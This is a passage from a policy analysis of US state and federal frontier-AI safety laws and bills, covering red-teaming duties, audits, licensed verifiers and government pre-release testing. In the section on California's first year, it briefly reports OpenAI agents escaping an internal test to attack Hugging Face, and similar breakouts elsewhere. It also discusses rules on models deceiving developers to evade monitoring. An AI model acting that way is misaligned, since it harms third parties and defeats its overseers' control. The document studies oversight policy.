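- how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
- how it applies safeguards in response to those assessments
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
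- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps the developer took to follow its framework. A smaller frontier developer need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical document many already release with a model. They can redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted text for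 five years.

Some information goes only to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

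The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

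### Where the law stops short of ordering a test

SB 53 doesn't contain the words "red teaming" or "adversarial testing". Its nearest equivalent to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

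In practice, a large developer would find it hard to comply without assessing its models, because its framework must describe safeguards based on "the results of assessments" and each release report must summarise those results. But the developer chooses the method. Running a benchmark, asking a panel of experts for their opinion, or paying a skilled red team to attack the model for a month could each count as an assessment.

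Outside testing is optional too. The developer must describe its approach to using third parties and then report how far they were involved in assessing each model. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so, unless it had committed to outside testing in its framework.

That proviso makes a voluntary promise enforceable. Suppose a company promises in its published framework that before every release, an outside team will spend at least 200 hours trying to get help with a cyberattack from a version of the model without safeguards. If the company stops the team after 50 hours and releases the model, it has violated its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If the company claims the full 200 hours in its release report, it has probably also made a false statement. The state doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that a longer test would have found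 anything.

Someone still has to notice the missing 150 hours. SB 53 creates no power like the EU's to demand a developer's test logs or test the model, although Ziosi and colleagues write that the California approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The best source of evidence is likely to be an employee. The law forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. A member of the in-house red team would know how many hours the testers had worked and would usually qualify for this protection. A tester at an outside firm probably wouldn't qualify, because the protection covers employees of the developer.

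A company can also withdraw the promise. It can change its framework without an official's approval, and it has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. The wording appears to let a company drop the 200 hours, release the model, and tell the public afterwards.

### New York's version

New York repealed the first text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The first text covered models that passed the 10^26 threshold and had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Summaries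 written before the spring of 2026 therefore often describe provisions that will never apply.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, and it requires a framework on the same ten topics and the same kind of report at release. Like California's law, it doesn't require a red-team exercise, but it allows the Attorney General to sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The main differences concern detail, speed and the regulator's powers.

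| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Describes" how the developer approaches each topic | "Describes in detail" how the developer handles each topic |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
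| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, which large developers renew at least every two years |
| Who can add disclosure duties | The legislature | The new office, by regulation |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Not included |

The words "in detail" give New York a ground that California lacks for rejecting an empty framework. A developer that wrote only "we engage external experts where appropriate" would have described its approach to third-party assessment, but not in detail.

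New York's rule-making power could matter even more. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It might require developers to disclose how long the red team worked, what tools it had and whether it attacked a version of the model without safeguards. However, the power concerns information and doesn't obviously extend to ordering a test. The office will also charge large developers for its running costs, so it may be able to afford staff who can assess the disclosures.

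### What the first year in California produced

California was slow to set up its reporting system. Early in 2026 the Office of Emergency Services offered contact details but no official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The office now accepts both incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal risk, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In February Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

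The public can learn little from the incident reports. CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that nobody could obtain them through a public records request, and that even legislators' copies might omit what companies regard as trade secrets. The office will produce annual summaries, without names, from 1 January 2027, and New York's equivalent starts a year later.

The law's most visible test was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators made the details public instead.

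The definition of a critical safety incident explains how this could happen. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute ties such risks to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, which leaves the most room for argument, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, so a red team can provoke deception without triggering a report. The exclusion wouldn't clearly apply to OpenAI's agents, because they were taking a cybersecurity test rather than one designed to elicit deception.

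LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, concluded that state law "arguably" didn't require OpenAI to disclose the attack. It added that even a mandatory report would have contained very little. California requires the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether the event involved internal use. A report with only those facts wouldn't explain how the agents escaped or which safeguards had failed.

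This is a serious weakness in a law that exists to produce evidence. The attack showed a great deal about how models behave under test, but the reporting rule did not cover it because the harm was too small. The rule should cover near misses, which are more common than disasters and can provide many of the same lessons.

OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier efforts, has since asked for a stronger law. It wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would go beyond disclosure by requiring a particular precaution. In one respect events followed the order that the Carnegie report favours, with evidence coming before a more specific rule, but the evidence came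 from disclosures that SB 53 hadn't required, by the state's own interpretation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

### Will developers write vague frameworks?

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A careful lawyer would advise a company not to commit to a specific number of testing hours, because a company that promises 200 hours of outside testing can be fined for stopping at 50, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can stop after five and argue that it kept its word.

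In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments, KQED reported. The fines are a weak deterrent. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and it is negligible for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine for a company of either size would be at least €15 million.

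Supporters of disclosure reply that even a vague framework is public, so customers, journalists and insurers can compare it with a rival's more specific one. They add that the developer must publish results with each major release, and that a company with a vague method will have trouble making its results look convincing. The ban on misleading statements also limits how far it can exaggerate. If most frameworks turn out to be empty, supporters argue, legislators will have evidence that they need to prescribe more, and the law was meant to produce such evidence.

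These answers justify disclosure as a first step, but they hold only if outsiders can tell a good test from a poor one. Weak testing that a company reports honestly is even harder to spot in California than in the EU, because SB 53 doesn't require the developer to disclose the hours spent testing, the tools, the testers' access to the model or the failed attempts. New York's new office could adopt a rule asking for these details without new legislation. Companies would still be free to choose their tests, but outsiders could spot a weak choice much more easily.

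The reply about learning also depends on legislators acting on what they learn, and some have begun to. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois had already passed SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Wiener thinks California lost two years, and he told Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Newsom should have signed the broader bill in 2024.

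## The case for mandatory independent evaluation: audit laws and licensed verifiers

Under the EU's rules and California's SB 53, the company that built a model also runs most of the tests, interprets the results and writes the account that officials read. Supporters of independent evaluation want the law to involve someone outside the company. Illinois has passed such a law, California has set up a voluntary version, and a bill in Congress would have the federal government license private bodies to do the work. The outsider's duties differ greatly among these measures, and none of them expressly requires anyone to attack a model.

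### Why an outsider should check

The argument for independent evaluation starts with incentives. If a red team finds a serious weakness a week before launch, the developer has to choose between a delay and a risky release, and the testers work for the people who would lose money from the delay. Even without lying, the testers can skew the result by stopping early, interpreting an ambiguous finding generously, or describing a modest test in impressive language. An outsider whose fee doesn't depend on the launch has less reason to do any of this.

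Publishing more information wouldn't solve the problem, according to Brundage and colleagues' auditing paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. They argue that many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, a public report can't include a working method for getting weapons advice from a model. An auditor bound by confidentiality can study the method, check whether the company has blocked it, and tell the public whether the company's safety claim is true.

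Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, favours evaluation by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government approves to assess AI developers. The government decides who qualifies and can withdraw its approval, while the IVO hires the specialists and chooses the methods. Tests could then change as quickly as the models do, without a new statute each time, and the government would not need to build its own large laboratory. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the goal as an independent way to evaluate whether safeguards perform as intended.

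State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also made a political case for it, saying California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so (Office of Sen. McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

People use "audit" and "independent evaluation" for several different jobs. In the earlier example, a developer promised 200 hours of outside red teaming and stopped after 50. Someone checking compliance would need access to records to compare the promise with the logs, and would find 150 hours missing. Someone reviewing the tests would need expertise in testing to judge whether even 200 hours, with the tools the testers had, could have revealed the danger. A new red team would need access to the model itself to attack it and see what happened. If a law requires only the compliance check, it can't be expected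 to reveal dangers that the developer missed.

### What the Illinois auditor must do

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had also wanted its audit requirement in the California and New York laws, but neither final law kept it.

The law covers the same large developers as SB 53. Each must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

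Under the engrossed text (a version printed during the bill's passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. That section closely follows SB 53's rules on frameworks, release reports and misleading statements. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. DLA Piper and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe the enacted law's audit in similar terms.

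This does not require the auditor to attack the model or repeat a test. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. That should include the red team's logs. Whether it includes the model is less clear, because an auditor can usually establish whether a company followed its own procedure without access to the model.

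Even so, Illinois's audit addresses a gap in California's law, under which the state may never learn about the missing 150 hours unless an employee reports them. The Illinois auditor has access to the records and must check them every year. If the auditor reports the shortfall, the Attorney General has initial evidence for a case, since a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to a developer that doesn't commission an audit.

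The audit does much less about a vague framework. If the developer promised only "appropriate" testing, an auditor may have to accept five hours as substantial compliance. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the recommendations required by law are about how to ensure compliance, and a company can comply fully with a poor plan. The ban on misleading statements lets the auditor do slightly more. A developer might announce that extensive testing had found no serious cyber risk when its staff had spent one afternoon on it. The auditor could compare the announcement with the logs and report it as misleading. That would show whether the developer described its tests honestly, but the auditor would still not have established whether the tests were adequate.

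There is a practical reason for such a narrow audit. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. The profession has long experience of checking whether an organisation followed a written procedure, but it has no comparable standard for judging whether a red team tried hard enough. MultiState points out that the 2028 start also gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

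The public will get a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. Officials will also get the redacted copy, and the text entitles them only to a redacted version even if they request the report. If the developer removed the details of a failed safeguard to protect its security, the Attorney General might have to go to court to see them.

### California's voluntary verifiers

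Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the new chapter doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although some headlines described the new laws as requiring audits.

SB 813 instead lets auditors apply for official designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating an IVO and work out when to suspend or end a designation. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical skill, and stays independent of the companies it assesses. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards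 and methods.

An IVO could therefore include red teaming in its methods, but the law doesn't require it to. The law defines a "covered AI audit" even more narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in a July analysis from the California State Assembly, also included assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition dropped those assessments. CIO Dive describes SB 813 as setting out how verifiers can assess models for compliance with state law, which is therefore broader than the final text supports.

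A developer might still hire an IVO because an audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that expects lawsuits may find that worth paying for. But it may also prefer the approved method least likely to produce embarrassing findings, and SB 813 sets no minimum depth for the test.

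AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors must avoid financial ties that would impair their independence and give each client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law's requirements. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Like SB 813, AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to attack a model. Its digest mainly covers the auditor's conduct and doesn't specify the technical content of the audit.

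Illinois requires audits but has not set up a system for approving auditors. California will approve auditors, though it won't require anyone to use them, and an Illinois developer could use its list to find a competent one. But California's criteria aren't due until the day the first Illinois audit duties begin, and the register may not open until a year later.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

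Members of Congress have proposed both requiring independent checks and licensing the organisations that do them. The first version was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would have required every large developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. The IVO would have checked whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and protected whistleblowers, including independent contractors. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

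In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the more detailed *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which divides developers into three tiers.

Under the federal bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report with each new model. A large frontier developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because the bill counts spending, it covers companies that the state laws miss. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI development would be exempt from the main duties in California and Illinois, but would count as large under the federal bill. The Commerce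 Department could later raise these thresholds but not lower them.

A large developer would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that the developer had followed it. The wording closely resembles the Illinois law, but usefully extends the auditor's access to "records, personnel, systems". Auditors could therefore interview the testers and, where reasonably necessary, examine the software they used.

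Under the July bill, only very large developers would also need an IVO, a narrower requirement than in the June draft. The draft would have required a company with $600 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending to get a judgement on whether its framework was adequate, but the July bill would require only a compliance audit. The change limits the most demanding reviews to a handful of companies, which may be all that the first IVOs could handle. However, a company can train a dangerous model on less than $10 billion.

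### How an IVO gets its licence and what it assesses

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs under rules due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep up with technical change, and how it would check that developers corrected their failings. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate.

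A very large developer would then hire a licensed IVO to assess its framework, governance, risk monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks". The assessment would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells. The IVO would judge whether these measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which they do if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

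This goes far beyond a compliance audit. The IVO would have to consider whether the developer's tests could have found the danger, since a framework that relies on poor tests is hardly adequate. But the bill doesn't require the IVO to run its own tests. It mentions red teaming only in the clause that limits state laws. The Under Secretary could require red teaming by rule, because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments. An IVO could also commit to red teaming in its plan, and it would risk its licence if departing from the plan materially impaired its work.

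| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act annual audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have the check | Large developers, from 2028 | Nobody | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Must the outsider check that the developer followed its framework? | Yes | Only if a client asks for it | Yes | Yes |
| Must the outsider judge whether the tests and safeguards are good enough? | No | No | No | Yes |
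| Must the outsider attack the model? | No | No | No | Only if federal rules or the IVO's licensed plan require it |

The reference to "detected" risks means that a developer whose weak tests found nothing has none to mitigate. An IVO that only read the developer's results and checked its response to them could approve the developer. To catch the problem, the IVO would have to decide that the tests were inadequate, and the most convincing way to show that is to attack the model and find something the developer missed.

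The benefit test is also difficult to apply. Suppose a model brings $30 billion in benefits a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes easily if the annual chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 20, an expected loss of $50 billion. IVOs cannot currently determine from red teaming which of these figures is closer to the truth, so two competent IVOs could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently useful model could be very dangerous and still pass.

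### Access, reports and corrections

An IVO would have a right to timely access to unredacted materials, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. If the developer materially limited what the IVO could see, the IVO would have to record this in its report. A regulator could then tell whether an IVO that found no problems had been given limited access.

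The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was correcting any failings, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the corrections were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion. The developer would also publish a redacted version of the report, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full one.

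AI development can change a lot in six months, so the bill adds two faster ways to update findings. If new information or a change to the model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or to reproduce an earlier finding. This could lead to new testing, since it is hard to reproduce a red-team result without attacking the model again.

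The bill is weakest when a developer answers every report on time but doesn't fix the problem. Developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a required response or misrepresenting what they had done. But the bill doesn't generally require them to carry out an IVO's recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to decide by rule when correction becomes mandatory, so much of the law's force would depend on rules not yet written.

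The bill protects the IVO itself from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The main check on it would be the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This rule gives an IVO a good reason to report doubts that its client would rather leave out. The government would still have to discover the IVO's error, either through its own tests or after an accident.

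### Emergency orders and state laws

If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without an IVO's warning and could act against any frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO.

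The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final one. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts no more than 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

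Except on constitutional grounds, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. This would let the government act quickly, but it would also give one political appointee broad discretion, which the definition of imminent catastrophic risk does little to limit. The term means a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, any model that carries such a risk today could qualify, even if no disaster is close.

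The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets. The override is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the first compulsory state audits might never take place, though the federal annual audit would replace them fairly closely. The July bill has no whistleblower section, so developers' own red teamers would still depend on state law for protection.

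### What the supporters stand to gain

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which relies on registered evaluators. Under both proposals, outsiders would examine the most capable models, and imminent risks would have to be reported within 72 hours. The main difference is who can halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt development first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's bill would require the government to persuade a judge before a halt. A judge offers better protection against a political or mistaken order, but may need days to understand evidence that an IVO has spent months gathering.

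Both companies have commercial reasons to want a federal law. One set of national rules is cheaper to follow than several state versions, and a favourable report from a licensed IVO could reassure customers and insurers. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, yet it also supports a federal bill that its sponsors intend to displace much of that law. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants stricter rules from either government, but under the bill California would lose much of its power to set them.

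The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties fall on developers that have spent at least $10 billion. A start-up would face lighter duties, but the annual audit would still take a larger share of its budget. Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, and that concern applies only partly to this Act.

The other supporters aren't neutral either. AVERI exists to make AI auditing more common, Fathom has tied its reputation to the IVO model, and a compulsory market would give evaluation firms customers who are required to buy. These interests don't make their case wrong, and people who know how to evaluate models are the most likely to notice that developers do it badly. But they have more reason to argue for an outside check than for a demanding one, because a firm can serve many more clients by reviewing documents than by attacking models.

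## The case for government testing before release

The outside evaluators in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act are private organisations. Some members of Congress, and at least one large developer, think private evaluators can't do the most important tests alone, because judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes knowledge that governments keep secret. They want the government to test the most capable models before release.

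### What the government brings to a test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists what the US government has that no company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, secure computing, and the ability to coordinate with other governments.

Suppose a red team asks a model for help with making a nerve agent and gets a fluent ten-step answer. A private chemist can check the chemistry, but the danger also depends on whether the answer would get an attacker past the steps at which earlier plots failed. Intelligence agencies keep much of what they know about such plots secret and can't share it with a testing firm whose staff have no security clearances. In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said that outside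 testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

The government can also make every company wait for testing before release, which a private evaluator has no power to do. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October that the industry has "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

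The claim that the government is independent is weaker. The government loses no sales when a launch is delayed, but it also buys AI and sometimes has disputes with the companies that supply it. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* mentions a legal dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over the military's use of the company's AI. An agency that tested Anthropic's models during such a dispute would be under political pressure.

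Classified knowledge also matters for only some tests, such as those for weapons and cyberattack capabilities. An intelligence agency has no special insight into whether a hiring tool discriminates or an email assistant reveals private messages.

### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

The US government already tests frontier models through CAISI, but no statute requires developers to take part. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, explains that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses largely on national security. A developer can therefore withhold a model or limit what the testers see. CAISI's position is also insecure. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by rebranding the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft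 proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, also tests models by agreement. It is a research body with no power to delay a release. Developers trust its skilled staff, which helps to explain why it could test Anthropic's Mythos when the European Commission could not. However, developers can end its access whenever they want.

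President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. MeriTalk says this period comes before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, while O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, places it before public release. The difference matters to hospitals and banks that rely on early access to find weaknesses in their own systems because, by MeriTalk's account, the government would see the model first.

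Because the order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, a developer could in principle refuse the review and release its model the same day. In May, Hatheway had objected to an earlier version of the plan, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a review the companies helped design wouldn't be independent of them.

### Do releases already need approval?

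Within weeks of the order, the government was restricting releases anyway. In mid-June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, days after unveiling them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

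On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. O'Brien reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI called this a temporary step and said such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews reposted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases by private companies.

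That denial may be literally true, because officials approved customers and not the release itself, but the difference is small for a company that can sell only to approved customers. The public evidence is strongest for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both companies confirmed the restrictions on them. Other accounts describe a lasting practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) stated that a bill to license models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

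How these decisions relate to any red-team result is unclear. According to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), Anthropic said the Commerce Department had mentioned only a vague risk that the company's models could fall into the wrong hands. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't test its model against them before asking for permission, and an outsider can't tell whether officials applied them fairly.

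### How four bills would make testing compulsory

The bills before Congress would replace this informal practice with a legal duty. They differ over who tests a model and whether a bad result can stop its release.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a set level of computing power would have to take part and to hand over code, training data and weights if the department asked for them.

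This bill sets an unusually specific standard for the red team. The testing must "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques that officials expect in the real world, and the red teams must have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". A team imitating a foreign intelligence service would need skilled programmers, custom software and perhaps weeks of attempts, as the real attacker would have. The bill also calls for classified testing and, where feasible, blind evaluations and independent third-party assessments.

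But the bill sets no pass mark. A developer may release a model only if it takes part in the programme and supplies the requested material, and violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release the model. The bill also does not specify whether the developer must wait for the report. The sponsors designed the programme mainly to produce evidence for later legislation. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

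Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November 2026 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give the test result more force. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about the model's training, their own safety tests and their release plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

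The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it had carried out the agency's recommendations. If the NSA found that a model could write working attacks on hospital networks, for example, it might recommend a stronger filter, and the developer would have to add the filter before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

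OpenAI's proposal resembles this bill except in who makes the final decision. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation of their capabilities and safeguards, once CAISI was ready, and would let developers release a model if CAISI finished late. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to make them, and would have to publish the findings and its own response.

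The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external use, according to Hashim and colleagues. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which the standards institute NIST would lead testing.

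Testing before internal use is an important addition because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company, and a review that began shortly before public release would have come too late. The draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to prohibit fully automated AI research.

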